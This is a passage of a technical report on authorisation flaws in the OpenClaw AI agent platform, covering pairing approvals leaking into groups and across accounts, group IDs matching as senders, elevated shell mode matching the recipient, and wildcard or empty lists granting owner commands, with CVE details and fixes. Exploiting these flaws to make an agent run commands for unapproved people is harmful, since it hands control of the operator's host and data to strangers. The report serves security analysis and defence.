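# Access-control failures across channels and group chats in AI agent platforms

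## How does a chat-based agent decide whose messages to obey?

A multi-channel AI agent connects a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to several messaging services, such as Telegram, Slack and Signal, and acts on the messages it receives. It can reply, read files, browse the web and run commands on the computer that hosts it. Strangers can often message it too, since many services let anyone contact an account whose name or number they know. The agent therefore needs rules about whose messages to obey. Access control is the part of the software that applies those rules, and it fails when the agent does something for a person who never had permission to ask for it.

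The operator is the person who installs, configures and owns the agent. A channel is a messaging service connected to the agent, and an account is one of the agent's logins on a channel. For instance, an agent may have a work account and a private account on Telegram. Slack and Discord call the rooms inside their services "channels", but this report calls them groups or rooms.

Most of the public evidence about such failures comes from OpenClaw, an open-source agent. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) dates the agent's first release, under the name Clawdbot, to November 2025. It became Moltbot in January 2026 because of a trademark dispute, then OpenClaw on January 29. Within weeks of first becoming popular, it had over 100,000 stars from users of the code-hosting site GitHub. Its version numbers start with the year and month, so *v2026.10.1*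 belongs to October 2026. Other agents have a similar general design. Hermes, from the AI company Nous Research, connects to more than 20 messaging platforms through one process, according to the company's *Gateway Internals*.

### From a chat message to a command on the machine

Suppose the operator is travelling and sends the agent a Telegram message asking for a document on their home computer. OpenClaw first handles the message with an adapter, the code that connects one channel to the agent. The adapter fetches the message from Telegram and translates it into a common format. The result contains the text, a sender identifier (on Telegram, a number belonging to one user), and a conversation identifier for the chat where the message appeared.

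Suwansathit and colleagues traced the next steps in the code. The adapter checks the sender against the channel's allowlists, which contain the identifiers whose messages or commands the agent accepts. If the sender passes, the adapter computes a session key, a label that ties the message to a stored conversation, and puts the message in a queue at the gateway. The queue keeps messages for the same session in order. The gateway is one long-running process that, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, holds all the messaging connections.

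A component called the agent runtime then adds the earlier conversation and the agent's standing instructions to the message and sends everything to a language model. The model returns text or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something. The runtime handles some tool calls itself, such as reading a file, and passes others through the gateway to a process on the user's machine. That process runs them in an isolated container or directly in the machine's command shell. The answer returns to the Telegram chat along the same path.

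The session key selects which conversation history the model receives. A group's key contains the channel and the group's identifier, as in `agent:main:telegram:group:<id>`, so each group has its own history. Direct messages (DMs), the private conversations between one person and the agent, by default share a single history across all channels under the key `agent:main:main`, according to OpenClaw's *Channel routing*. The key does not affect what the sender may do, although it is easy to mistake for a permission. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* calls it "a routing selector, not an authorization token".

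So much depends on the sender check near the start of the path. The maintainers design each installation for one operator or a team whose members trust each other, and everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them. In the default set-up for a single operator, the agent runs commands on its host without asking for approval. In the code that Suwansathit and colleagues studied, each of 15 adapters implemented the allowlist rules separately, so the sender check had to be right in every one.

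The check combines two tasks that security engineers treat separately: authentication, which establishes who sent a message, and authorisation, which determines whether that sender is allowed to make the request. For chat messages, OpenClaw leaves most of the authentication to the messaging service. Telegram, for example, has already verified the user's login and attaches a numeric user ID to each message. The adapter must identify the sender by that ID rather than by the display name, which users can change at will. The agent has to handle all of the authorisation itself because Telegram has no record of what the operator permits.

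### Three permissions that look like one

Authorising a person in a multi-channel agent involves three decisions, and OpenClaw has separate settings for each.

#### May this person talk to the agent?

The `dmPolicy` setting governs direct messages. Its default, `pairing`, requires the operator to approve new people one at a time. Unknown senders "get a pairing code, not the agent" (OpenClaw, *Identity and roles*), and the agent does not process their messages. The code has eight characters and expires after an hour, and each account can have at most three pending requests. If a friend reads the code to the operator over the phone, for example, the operator knows the Telegram user is that friend and can approve the request from the command line or OpenClaw's control panel.

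The agent then saves the friend's identifier in the pairing store, a list it keeps separate from the written configuration. According to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, each entry belongs to one channel and one account, and approval gives access only to direct messages, not to groups.

OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* describes three alternatives to pairing. The `allowlist` setting blocks strangers without offering a code, `disabled` turns off direct messages, and `open` admits the public, provided the operator has also added the wildcard `*` to `allowFrom`, the list of accepted people that the operator enters by hand. Under `pairing`, the agent accepts direct messages from anyone in either `allowFrom` or the pairing store.

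#### May they do so in this conversation?

Group chats raise a different problem because every member can read the agent's answers, and members come and go without the operator's consent. An operator may let someone ask the agent things in private but not want that person to make it post in front of forty people.

The `groupPolicy` setting controls which group messages the agent accepts. According to OpenClaw's *Groups*, the default is `allowlist`, which admits only listed groups and senders, and an empty list blocks all group messages. Setting it to `disabled` blocks them regardless of the list, while `open` lifts the allowlists so that any member can address the agent. The maintainers consider `open` normal for a private room whose members the operator trusts, such as a family chat. They advise sender allowlists or a mention rule for groups that strangers can join.

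Another list, `groupAllowFrom`, names the people who may trigger the agent in groups. On Signal, it may also contain a group's identifier. If the operator doesn't set it, several channels fall back to `allowFrom`, the handwritten list for direct messages. They are not supposed to fall back to the pairing store, even though it also determines who may message the agent privately.

The mention rule applies after these checks. By default, the agent responds in a group only when someone addresses it. This keeps the agent from interrupting every exchange, but it doesn't control access, because any member can type the agent's name. On Telegram, replying to one of the agent's messages also counts as a mention, but it doesn't exempt the sender from `groupAllowFrom`.

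#### May they give control commands?

Most messages are ordinary requests that the model interprets, but a control command changes or steers the agent itself. In OpenClaw it usually begins with a slash: `/stop` aborts the current task, `/model` switches the language model, `/approve` confirms an action that is waiting for permission, and `/config` reads or rewrites the configuration. OpenClaw's *Slash commands* (version 2026.6.9) describes a fast path for messages that contain only a command. If the sender is accepted, the gateway executes the command immediately, bypassing the queue and the model. If the sender lacks permission, the gateway silently ignores the message. The permission check has to be right because commands on the fast path never reach the model, which might otherwise balk at a strange request from an unfamiliar person, though not reliably.

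The `commands.allowFrom` setting controls who may run commands. When the operator fills it in, it is the only source of permission for commands. Its entries list senders by channel and have no field for a conversation. When the operator leaves it unset, command permission follows the channel's allowlists and the pairing store, as the current OpenClaw's *Slash commands* explains. The code must then make the third decision from lists that exist for the other two, and must apply the pairing store only in direct messages. This evidently confused people, because an older version of OpenClaw's *Groups* has a passage headed "Common confusion", which explains that pairing approval for direct messages is different from permission in groups, and that commands in a group need their own group permission.

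Two further safeguards limit the damage a command can do. The most powerful commands, including `/config` and the one that runs shell instructions on the host, are off by default, according to OpenClaw's *Configuration*. Some also require the sender to be an owner, listed separately in `commands.ownerAllowFrom`. If no owner exists, the first person whom the operator approves for pairing from the command line automatically becomes one. Later approvals grant only direct-message access.

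### The check in its ideal form

All of this reduces to one function with five inputs:

`allow(sender, channel, account, conversation, action) → yes or no`

A permission, or grant, names a sender and has a scope: the channel, account, conversation and action for which the operator gave it. The access check should allow a message only if a single grant covers all five values. It must not combine grants that each cover only some of them. For example, if one grant admits a person in private chat and another admits a group, the two together should not allow that person to use the agent in the group.

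A sender identifier is meaningful only within its channel, because the same number can belong to different people on Telegram and on another service. The account matters when an operator keeps separate work and private logins. The action can be more specific than "request" or "command", since OpenClaw also lets operators restrict the tools available in a particular group or to a particular sender within it.

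A broad permission is an access-control failure only if it exceeds what the operator granted. For example, OpenClaw's access groups feature lets an operator define one set of trusted people, list their identifiers on each channel, and use that set for both private messages and groups. If the operator has configured this, a permission that holds everywhere is working as intended.

### Ana, Ben and the group of forty

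As an example of the intended behaviour, suppose Ana operates one agent on one Telegram account. When she installed it, she registered herself as owner and entered her own identifier in `allowFrom`. Later her colleague Ben wrote to the agent, received a code, and got Ana's approval. Both belong to G, a 40-member Telegram group that Ana has put on the agent's list of accepted groups. Since two people now write to the agent privately, she has followed the maintainers' advice and given each a separate session, so that Ben's private messages don't end up in the same history as hers.

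| Setting | What it controls | Ana's value |
|---|---|---|
| `dmPolicy` | Treatment of strangers in direct messages | `pairing` (the default) |
| `allowFrom` | People accepted in direct messages, entered by hand | Ana |
| Pairing store | People accepted in direct messages after a code | Ben |
| `groupPolicy` | Treatment of group messages | `allowlist` (the default) |
| `groupAllowFrom` | People who may use the agent in groups | Ana |
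| `commands.allowFrom` | People who may give commands | Unset, so the lists above decide |
| `commands.ownerAllowFrom` | People who may give owner-only commands | Ana |

The settings define two sets of people:

- In direct messages: `allowFrom` ∪ pairing store = {Ana, Ben}
- In group G: `groupAllowFrom` = {Ana}

The agent should translate a letter when Ben asks it to in a direct message. He can also send `/new` there to start a fresh session, because the pairing store determines command permission in direct messages. If he sends `/config`, it should have no effect, because he is not an owner and Ana has not enabled that command.

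Now Ben writes in G, addresses the agent by name and asks for the same translation. The sender, channel, account and action are the same as before, but the change of conversation should be enough for a refusal. G is an accepted group, so the check moves on to the sender and stops because Ben is not in `groupAllowFrom`. The agent should not start a task or call a tool for him. If he sends `/stop` or `/new` in G, the gateway should ignore it. Ana can use the agent in G by mentioning it, but the other 38 members cannot. If one of them writes to the agent privately, they should receive a pairing code in reply.

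The refusal stops Ben from triggering the agent, but it does not stop the agent from seeing his messages. If Ana quotes Ben's message when she addresses the agent, the model receives the quoted text under the default settings.

If a programmer leaves the conversation out of the function, however, Ben's private message and his message in G produce identical inputs and must get identical answers. The agent then either shuts Ben out of the private chat that Ana approved or lets him in everywhere, and Ana can't fix this by changing the names on her lists. *CVE-2026-32006 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, reports a real flaw of this kind with the same settings Ana uses, `dmPolicy=pairing` and `groupPolicy=allowlist`. It reports that OpenClaw versions before 2026.2.26 treated people in the pairing store as if they were on the group allowlist.

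## How does an approval given in one conversation come to count in another?

The earliest published case concerns OpenClaw's iMessage adapter. According to GCVE's *OpenClaw iMessage group allowlist authorization inherited DM pairing-store identities* (2026), the adapter accepted people in groups because the operator had approved them for direct messages. The flaw affected versions up to 2026.2.13, and the maintainers fixed it in 2026.2.14. GitHub published a security advisory about it on 18 February 2026 (GHSA-g34w-4xqq-h79m, CVE-2026-26328).

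### How two lists became one

Before the adapter checks who wrote a group message, it computes an effective list, the one it actually compares the sender with. In the affected versions this was the union of two lists, meaning everyone who appears on at least one of them:

`effective group list = groupAllowFrom ∪ pairing store`

Suppose that Ana's agent and the group G are on iMessage instead of Telegram, with the same settings as before. She has entered only herself in `groupAllowFrom`, and the pairing store contains only Ben:

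`{Ana} ∪ {Ben} = {Ana, Ben}`

When Ben addresses the agent in G, the adapter finds him on the effective list and the agent starts work, though nobody approved him there. Ana would not see this in her configuration, where her group list still contains one name, because the adapter adds the pairing store to that list only while it handles a message.

She also can't keep Ben out by editing `groupAllowFrom`, because a union only adds people. She would have to remove him from the pairing store, which would also end his private access, or close G to everyone.

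The result is worse for an operator who has approved people by pairing code but never written a list. An empty group list is supposed to block every group message, but the platform combines that list with the pairing approvals. Once the operator approves Ben, the combined list is no longer empty, so the first pairing approval also switches the agent on in groups.

The corrected code computes the two lists separately:

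`effective direct-message list = allowFrom ∪ pairing store = {Ana, Ben}`

`effective group list = groupAllowFrom = {Ana}`

The corrected code keeps the union for direct messages, which is right because pairing exists to admit people there. A comment in that code, visible in OpenClaw's *refactor(imessage): split monitor inbound processing*, states that "group access must come from explicit group allowlist config". An automated test there puts a paired person in a group that the operator has not accepted, and checks that the agent ignores both a message that mentions the agent and the command `/status`.

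That code may not have fully closed the gap for commands. To decide whether someone in a group could give a control command, the adapter checked the sender against both effective lists, including the direct-message list, which contained the pairing store. It then passed both results to a shared function as `authorizers`. If one positive result is enough, as the name suggests, Ben's pairing would still help him give commands in any group where he is allowed to talk to the agent. That would break the documented rule that group commands need separate group permission.

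### What Ben needs, and what he gets

A stranger could not have used the iMessage flaw. Several things had to be true:

- The pairing store already contained Ben's identifier, normally because Ana had approved his code.
- Ben and the agent's iMessage account were both in the group.
- `groupPolicy` was `allowlist`. Under `open` Ben would have had access anyway, and under `disabled` the adapter drops group messages before it looks at any list of senders.
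- The group passed a second check. OpenClaw's iMessage documentation describes a register of accepted groups, which the adapter applies only once the operator has put something in it.
- Ben addressed the agent by name, if the group had a working mention rule.

Ana has listed G in the register, so Ben gets through in G and in no other group. If she had listed no groups, access would have depended on the sender list alone, and Ben's one approval would have counted in every iMessage group that contained the agent's account.

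Ben could already use the agent in private, so he gains less than a stranger would. In G, though, the agent answers in front of forty people. It also works with the group's history, which may include tasks it did for Ana before Ben joined. Whatever he writes becomes part of that history and can affect her later requests. With command permission, he can stop her tasks or reset the group's session. If Ana has given the agent more tools in G than in private chats because she assumed only she could use it there, Ben gets those tools too.

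The advisory's score is 6.5 out of 10 on CVSS 3.1, the standard severity scale. The score reflects harm to integrity, meaning changes that a person had no permission to make, but no harm to confidentiality. That fits a case in which Ben can already ask for the same files privately, but it fits less well if the group has extra tools.

### Why the merge looked reasonable

A later OpenClaw commit, *fix(security): keep DM pairing allowlists out of group auth*, gives the clearest view of the programmers' thinking. It removed the same union from the LINE and Mattermost adapters and from a function that several channels share. The old Mattermost code adds the pairing store to the direct-message list and then, a few lines later, to the group list. The second step reads like a natural continuation of the first.

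Both lists store people the operator knows as plain text identifiers, so a phone number that Ana approved for private chat looks exactly like one she approved for groups. The group check needs to establish whether the operator has accepted a person in groups, and only `groupAllowFrom` contains that information. Merging the lists gives a more complete answer to a broader question, whether the operator knows the person.

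The leak was more than a typing error, because the old tests for the shared function would have failed if a programmer had removed it. One test supplied a group list containing `group:abc` and a pairing store containing `owner3`, and it passed only if the effective group list contained both. The fix changed the expected result to `group:abc` alone. The maintainers also renamed another test from "includes storeAllowFrom when dmPolicy is pairing", where `storeAllowFrom` is the code's name for the pairing store, to "keeps group allowlist explicit when dmPolicy is pairing".

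Convenience was probably another reason for the merge. An operator who has just paired their own phone will expect the agent to recognise them in the family group, and the merge saves them from entering the same number in a second list. This would be harmless if the pairing store held only the operator's number, but it also holds those of every friend and colleague who ever got a code approved.

The fallback from an empty `groupAllowFrom` to `allowFrom` makes the boundary between private chats and groups harder to see, and the fix did not remove it. If Ana adds a friend to `allowFrom` with only private chats in mind, she can still admit that friend to groups unintentionally. Unlike the behavior that was fixed, however, this fallback is documented, Ana can see the names in her configuration, and she can end the fallback by filling in `groupAllowFrom`. Operators who want one list for both purposes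 can define an access group.

### From one account to another

An approval can also spread between two accounts of the same agent. Suppose Ana gives the agent two Telegram accounts, one for work and one for private matters. Ben writes to the work account, gets a code, and Ana approves him. If he later writes to the private account, he should receive a new code, because Ana has made no decision about him there.

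In versions before 2026.2.26 the agent could simply answer him. The reason is visible in OpenClaw's documentation for version 2026.2.3, according to which the agent saved approved people in a file called `<channel>-allowFrom.json`. Telegram therefore had one file, `telegram-allowFrom.json`, however many Telegram accounts the operator connected. Ana's decision and the saved record differ by one value:

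`Ana's decision: (Telegram, work account, Ben)`

`saved record: (Telegram, Ben)`

The private account's adapter opens the same file, finds Ben's number and lets him in. OSV's *OpenClaw has cross-account DM pairing authorization bypass via unscoped pairing store access* (2026) lists this flaw as GHSA-vjp8-wprm-2jw9 and CVE-2026-32067, with low severity scores of 3.7 on CVSS 3.1 and 2.0 on CVSS 4.0. Operators with a single account per channel were not affected. For others, the consequences depend on what each account gives access to. OpenClaw uses the account when choosing which agent handles a message, so Ben's approval to message an agent with access to Ana's work calendar could also have let him message one with access to her private mail.

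In the iMessage code from after the group fix, the adapter reads the pairing store using only the channel's name. It leaves out the account's identifier, although that value is available and the next statement passes it to the function that decides what to do with the message.

Version 2026.2.26 enforced the account "consistently across core and extension message channels", according to the copy of the advisory at Corgea, a security company. According to OpenClaw's documentation from after the change, each additional account has its own file, with the account's identifier in the file name, while the default account still uses the old file.

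Keeping the old file presumably spared operators from approving everyone again. But the file could contain approvals from every account, and earlier versions hadn't recorded which account each approval was for. If Ana's private account is the default one, Ben's old entry still admits him there after the update. No program can sort these entries afterwards, so Ana would have to go through the names herself.

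### A command that wrote to the wrong list

The old file soon caused another flaw. OpenClaw's `/allowlist` command lets an authorised person edit the lists of accepted people from inside a chat, and its `--store` option applies the edit to the pairing store. OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026), the entry for GHSA-pjvx-rx66-r3fg, reports the flaw in versions up to 2026.3.2.

Suppose Ana used the command to add Ben to the work account. The command correctly identified the work account and read its entries, but when it saved the new entry, it passed only the channel and Ben's identifier to the storage function. When called without an account, that function wrote to the old shared file. Ben therefore gained access to Ana's private account, which was the default and still read that file.

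Ben probably did not gain access to the work account, which reads only its own file. Ana's instruction would then have given him access somewhere she did not intend, instead of to the work account. He might complain that he can't use the work account, but nobody has a reason to report the unintended access.

The code before and after the repair, in OpenClaw's *Auto-reply*, points to another consequence that the advisory does not mention. The call that removed people also left out the account. If Ana had used the command to remove Ben's entry from the work account's own file, it would have searched the old file and left the real entry in place. The reply would still have included the word "removed", because that word came from the action she requested, regardless of what the storage function found. An operator could therefore believe they had withdrawn a permission that still worked.

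Only someone with permission to run `/allowlist` can trigger this flaw, and an honest operator does so by using the command as intended. It scores 5.4, higher than the broader account leak. In version 2026.3.7, the maintainers passed the account along with every such edit. Removing a person from the default account now also deletes any entry for them in the old file.

A limit on pairing requests had a similar history. In February the documentation described a maximum of three pending requests per channel, which matched a store that did not distinguish between accounts. Version 2026.2.26 separated the accounts, but the limit still counted requests across the whole channel. Corgea's *OpenClaw* lists this as a flaw in versions from 2026.2.26 until it was fixed in 2026.3.31. The flaw gives nobody access, but three strangers who write to Ana's private account can prevent a new colleague from getting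 a code on the work account.

### How a grant loses its scope

In the notation of the previous section, a grant covers a sender *s*, a channel *c*, an account *a*, a conversation *k* and an action *x*. The old pairing store kept only two of the five:

`grant: (s, c, a, k, x)`

`saved: (s, c)`

When the same person writes from another account *a′* or in another conversation *k′*, checking this store can only show whether it contains *(s, c)*, so the result is the same for every account and conversation. Unless the surrounding code restricts where it uses that result, an approval given for one account or conversation applies to all of them.

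OpenClaw kept the pairing store separate from the group list, and only that separation showed that the store's entries applied to direct messages. The iMessage adapter merged the two when it read them, so nothing then distinguished Ben's entry from Ana's. The account leak began earlier, when the agent saved the approval without its account, so no adapter could have told the accounts apart. By the time of the `/allowlist --store` failure, the storage could hold the account, but the command didn't supply it.

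How well a patch can repair the loss depends on where the loss happens. Correcting the iMessage computation worked for all existing approvals at once, because everyone in the pairing store had been approved only for direct messages, but correcting how accounts were stored helped only with later approvals.

The software's handling of missing values also matters. If the storage function had rejected calls without an account, the programmer would have noticed the mistake the first time they ran the command. Instead, the function accepted the call and interpreted it as it had before separate accounts existed, which gave it a wider scope.

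OpenClaw has since moved the pairing store into a database. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, each entry's key contains the channel and the account, and the channels no longer merge the old files into the store. The key doesn't include the conversation. The code that reads an entry must still enforce the rule that it counts only in direct messages, so an adapter that ignores the rule could still let Ben into G. Storing the full scope with each grant would remove the dependence on each adapter to apply that rule.

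## How can one permission entry open the agent to a whole group?

In the cases so far, an approval for one person applied in too many places. A single entry can also admit too many people, and three programming errors have caused this in OpenClaw: the code accepted the wrong kind of identity, reused the result of one check for a different check, or treated a missing value as permission.

`commands.allowFrom` lists the people who may give control commands, but it also accepted group identifiers. If an operator added a group's identifier, every member of that group could give commands there. OSV's *GHSA-2ch6-x3g4-7759* (2026) lists the flaw as affecting versions up to 2026.2.22-2, with a fix in 2026.2.23 and a CVSS 4.0 score of 7.1.

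### A group on a list of people

The maintainers added `commands.allowFrom` so that operators could restrict commands to specific users while keeping chat open to others, according to the changelog entry in OpenClaw's *Commands*. Suppose Ana wants to do this in G, which this time is a WhatsApp group. She trusts its members with ordinary requests, so she has set `groupPolicy` to `open`, but she wants to keep commands to herself. In `commands.allowFrom` she enters her own number and G's identifier, thinking that the second entry specifies where her commands should work.

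Ben now writes `/stop` in G. The adapter passes on his message with several fields, two of which matter here. `SenderId` identifies the person who wrote the message. `From` (`ctx.From` in the code) contains the message's origin, and what that means depends on the chat:

| Where Ben writes | `SenderId` | `From` |
|---|---|---|
| Direct message | Ben | Ben |
| Group G | Ben | G |

In a private chat the person and the conversation coincide, so either field will do. In a group only `SenderId` identifies Ben.

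A function called `resolveSenderCandidates()` collects the values under which a sender might appear on a list. It makes sense to collect more than one, because a WhatsApp user can have both an internal identifier and a phone number, and the operator may have entered either. But in OpenClaw's code from before the fix, the function always added `From` as well. The check then gave permission if any candidate was on the list:

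`candidates for Ben in G = {Ben, G}`

`commands.allowFrom = {Ana, G}`

`{Ben, G} ∩ {Ana, G} = {G}`

The two sets share a value, so the gateway runs Ben's command. The same happens for all 40 members, because G is among the candidates for every message written there. Someone who joins next month can give commands too, without any change to Ana's settings. Ana is unlikely to notice, since her own commands work in G as she expected.

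The members could stop her tasks, reset the group's session or switch the language model. Owner-only commands need a further check, but it used the same candidates, so if Ana had entered G in `commands.ownerAllowFrom`, the code would have treated every member as an owner. The advisory does not mention this. The flaw can be exploited only if the group's settings accept messages from other members. If Ana had kept `groupPolicy` at `allowlist` with only herself in `groupAllowFrom`, the adapter should have dropped Ben's message before it reached the command check.

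`resolveSenderCandidates()` existed before the `commands.allowFrom` setting, and the programmers reused it unchanged. In all five automated tests they wrote for the setting, `From` identifies the same person as the sender's own field, as it would in a private chat. None of the tests contains a group message, so they could not have caught the error.

### What the fix changed

Since version 2026.2.23, the function has used `From` only as a last resort. In OpenClaw's corrected code, three conditions must hold:

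- The adapter has supplied no other identifier for the sender.
- The chat type is "direct", or the adapter has not supplied one.
- The value does not look like a conversation.

To check the last condition, the code searches the value for strings known to identify a conversation. These include `@g.us`, which appears in WhatsApp group addresses, and labels such as `channel:`, `group:`, `thread:` and `room:`.

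The maintainers presumably kept the fallback for adapters that identify the sender of a private message only through `From`. Without it, people on those channels would have lost their commands. The remaining gap is narrow, because an adapter would have to leave out both the sender and the chat type, and the group's identifier would have to lack every mark on the list. A Matrix room identifier can meet that last condition, since it looks like `!abc:example.org` and has none of those marks unless the adapter adds one. A programmer who connects a new service therefore has to supply the sender or the chat type, or check that the list covers the service's group identifiers.

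Ana's entry for G now matches nobody. If it had been her only entry, the update would have removed her own permission to run commands, because `commands.allowFrom`, when filled in, is the only source of that permission.

### How far was this the operator's mistake?

The documentation describes the entries in `commands.allowFrom` as sender IDs, such as `user:123`. The maintainers never offered the setting for groups, but entering a group there gives every member access to commands. Some operators who did this probably wanted everyone in the group to have that access.

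But Ana's reading of her entry was also reasonable, because a group's identifier does name a place in other OpenClaw settings, such as the register of accepted groups. She took G to restrict where the people on the list may give commands, which would give permission to one person, but the old code gave permission to forty people. It also accepted the entry without a warning, although the later fix shows that a program can recognise many group identifiers by their form.

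The operator made the first mistake, but the code determined how much damage it did. A check meant to compare individual people should not succeed because two groups match. The score of 7.1 still seems high for a flaw that depends on such an unusual entry. It rests on the assumptions that an attack needs no special conditions on the operator's side and seriously harms integrity. Cybersecurity Help's *Authorization bypass through user-controlled key in OpenClaw* (2026) assumes limited harm and rates the same flaw as low.

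Operators may have good reasons to admit everyone in a room. OpenClaw's *Access groups* describes an entry type that now lets them do this for private messages on Discord. The type, `discord.channelAudience`, accepts direct messages from anyone who can currently view a particular Discord room. When a message arrives, the agent checks with Discord that the sender can view the room, and refuses access if Discord can't confirm it. The operator has to choose this type explicitly, so a room's identifier does not accidentally become a permission for its members.

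The same confusion later arose through no fault of the operator. BlueBubbles is a program that gives other software access to iMessage. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-53860* (2026), OpenClaw's BlueBubbles adapter could match allowlist entries against information about the conversation instead of the sender's stable identity. A participant who influenced that information could get answers meant for people on the list. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.5.7. Its severity score is low, at 2.3, partly because an attack is more complicated and requires particular conditions.

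### When the recipient counts as the sender

Operators can confine the agent's commands to a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine. Elevated mode lets the agent run commands outside the sandbox, directly on the gateway's host, and the `/elevated full` command also skips the usual approval prompts. The setting `tools.elevated.allowFrom` lists the people who may use elevated mode.

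Before version 2026.2.22, OpenClaw checked more than the sender against the elevated `allowFrom` list, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's elevated allowFrom accepted broader identity signals than specified within sender-scoped authorization* (2026, GHSA-f6h3-846h-2r8w). One of the extra values was `ctx.To`, the recipient. CVE Reports' *Authorization Bypass in OpenClaw via Improper Recipient Validation* (2026) points out that the recipient is the agent itself, so an operator who put the agent's own identity on the list opened elevated mode to others.

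That sounds like an entry nobody would make, but on WhatsApp it can be the obvious one. WhatsApp has no separate bot user, as OpenClaw's documentation on groups explains, and the agent can work through the operator's own account. Ana's phone number is then also the agent's number. She puts it on the list to give herself elevated mode, and Ben sends the agent a private message:

`From = Ben's number, To = Ana's number`

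`tools.elevated.allowFrom = {Ana's number}`

Ben's message would pass the check because he wrote *to* someone on the list. Ana's entry is correct here, so this is a clearer flaw than the group entry in `commands.allowFrom`. Ben would still need elevated mode to be available in the configuration, and he would need permission to give the `/elevated` command unless Ana had already switched the mode on for the session or made it the default.

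The maintainers treat the fix as hardening, an extra layer of protection, because they expect people to use OpenClaw alone or in trusted groups. The advisory rates the flaw as moderate, with limited harm to integrity, but CVE Reports scores it 9.8 out of 10.

Version 2026.2.22 no longer matches entries against the recipient. It also ignores changeable names unless the operator marks an entry as a name. But the new code, in OpenClaw's *fix(security): tighten elevated allowFrom sender matching*, still treats `From` as one of the sender's identities and doesn't check the chat type or the form of the value. If an adapter puts the group in `From`, an entry for that group in `tools.elevated.allowFrom` would still match every member who writes there.

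The maintainers recognised and corrected that danger in the command check one version later, after another report from @jiseoung. They don't seem to have made the same correction in elevated mode. In April 2026, OpenClaw's *Elevated Mode* still stated that an entry without a prefix matches the "Sender ID, E.164, or From field" (E.164 is the international format for phone numbers). A later version may have narrowed the match without a change to that page.

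### From permission to talk to ownership

In versions before 2026.4.21, a wildcard meant to let anyone message the agent could also let anyone give commands reserved for the owner (GHSA-c28g-vh7m-fm7v). For example, Ana might run a public help service on one channel and enter `*` in that channel's `allowFrom` so that anyone can ask a question. A stricter test of identifiers would not have prevented this flaw, because the code did not need to identify anyone.

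GitLab's Advisory Database (2026) gives three conditions. The channel's adapter had to require an owner for such commands, the channel had to accept everyone through the wildcard, and the operator had to have left `commands.ownerAllowFrom` empty. The code then had no owners to compare the sender with, so it used the channel's `allowFrom` instead:

`allowFrom = {*}`

`may talk to the agent: everyone`

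`may give owner-only commands: everyone`

This substitution often gives the right answer for a private agent. If `allowFrom` contains only Ana, the one person who may talk to the agent is also its owner. The programmers could easily overlook the difference between being allowed to talk to the agent and owning it until an operator opened the channel to the public.

A public agent is also more likely to lack an owner list. Because it accepts everyone, it issues no pairing codes, so there is no first approval to create an owner, and the operator has to remember to fill in the list by hand.

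The damage depends on which commands the operator has enabled. `/config` and `/debug` are off by default, so the only command in the advisory exposed by default is `/send`, which controls whether the agent may send messages in a session. The risk was much greater if the operator had enabled `/config`, because that command can change the permission lists. The flaw did not by itself give access to owner-only tools or to the host, and it scores 4.3 on CVSS 3.1. By version 2026.6.9, OpenClaw's documentation stated that a wildcard in `allowFrom` is not enough for owner-only commands where the adapter requires an owner.

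### When an empty list means everyone

The wildcard flaw depended partly on a missing value, because it occurred only when the operator had named no owner. A missing value alone caused another flaw, in the adapters for Google Chat and Zalouser, which connects personal accounts on Zalo, a Vietnamese messaging service. OSV's *CVE-2026-33578* (2026) gives this second flaw a score of 5.3 on CVSS 4.0.

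Suppose Ana sets `groupPolicy` to `allowlist` and adds a Google Chat space, G, to the accepted groups, but has not yet listed any senders. Because she hasn't decided who in G may use the agent, the safe result is that nobody can. In versions up to 2026.3.24, the adapter instead changed the sender policy from `allowlist` to `open`, the GitHub Advisory Database reports. Any member of G could then use the agent, even though the configuration still showed `allowlist`.

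The programmers may have worried that operators would think the software was broken if they listed a group and the agent answered nobody in it. The documentation also makes it easy to assume that listing a group admits everyone in it. In version 2026.6.9, its short overview of how the agent handles a group message lists a check of the group and then of the mention, with no separate check of the sender. But an operator who wants to admit everyone can set `open`, and Ana had chosen the other value. Version 2026.3.28 keeps the policy that the operator configured.

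A missing value can also remove a restriction the operator wrote. OSV's *CVE-2026-53854* (2026) reports that in OpenClaw versions before 2026.4.25, a wildcard in `commands.ownerAllowFrom`, the list of owners, could take effect across channels, in internal and browser-based chats. An entry in the list can begin with a channel's name, as in `telegram:*`, and the code skips entries that belong to a different channel. The older code suggests that this check failed in internal chats because the function that determines the channel returned no value. With no channel to compare, the code kept the entry but removed the word `telegram`, and the remaining `*` made everyone in the internal chat an owner. The flaw scores 6.0.

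OpenClaw still treats some empty lists as permission. If a channel's allowlist is empty, commands are "effectively open for that channel", according to OpenClaw's documentation from September 2026. In Telegram direct messages, by contrast, `dmPolicy: "allowlist"` with an empty `allowFrom` blocks everyone, and OpenClaw rejects the configuration as invalid.

The contradiction rarely matters in private chats, where someone who can't reach the agent can't send it a command either, but it can matter in groups. Suppose an operator sets `groupPolicy` to `open` and leaves both `allowFrom` and `commands.allowFrom` empty. The group policy lets every member reach the agent, and because both lists are empty, every member can also give it ordinary commands.

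The maintainers have also chosen this behaviour for the most powerful role, the owner. Shortly after version 2026.2.26, OpenClaw's *fix(auth): treat unconfigured-owner sessions as owner for ownerOnly tools* changed who may use the tools reserved for owners. If the operator has configured no owner list, anyone who writes in a private chat counts as an owner, provided that the agent can identify them. This suits someone who installs the agent for themselves and never fills in the list. But if Ana had left her owner list empty, Ben would have become an owner in his private chat as soon as she approved his code.

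Operators can use access groups, which are named sets of people, in their lists. By contrast, if Ana refers to a group called `operators` but forgets to define it, that entry admits nobody.

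## How can a stranger pass as an approved person or group?

An allowlist with the right scope can still admit a stranger if its entries are names the stranger can take. A stable identifier is a value a messaging service assigns to one account and never changes or gives to another. A mutable identifier is a name or handle that its holder can change or that someone else can later take. Many services supply both, and the adapter's programmer must choose which to compare with the allowlist.

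| Channel | Stable identifier | Mutable identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram | Numeric user ID, such as `123456789` | Username, such as `@ben` |
| Nextcloud Talk | `actor.id` | `actor.name`, the display name |
| Slack | User ID beginning with `U` | Display name |
| Matrix | User ID, such as `@ben:example.org` | Display name |

A stable identifier can be readable text rather than a number. For example, users can't change their Matrix user ID after registration. The display name next to it may look just as official, but users can change that at any time.

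### A display name that matches someone else's ID

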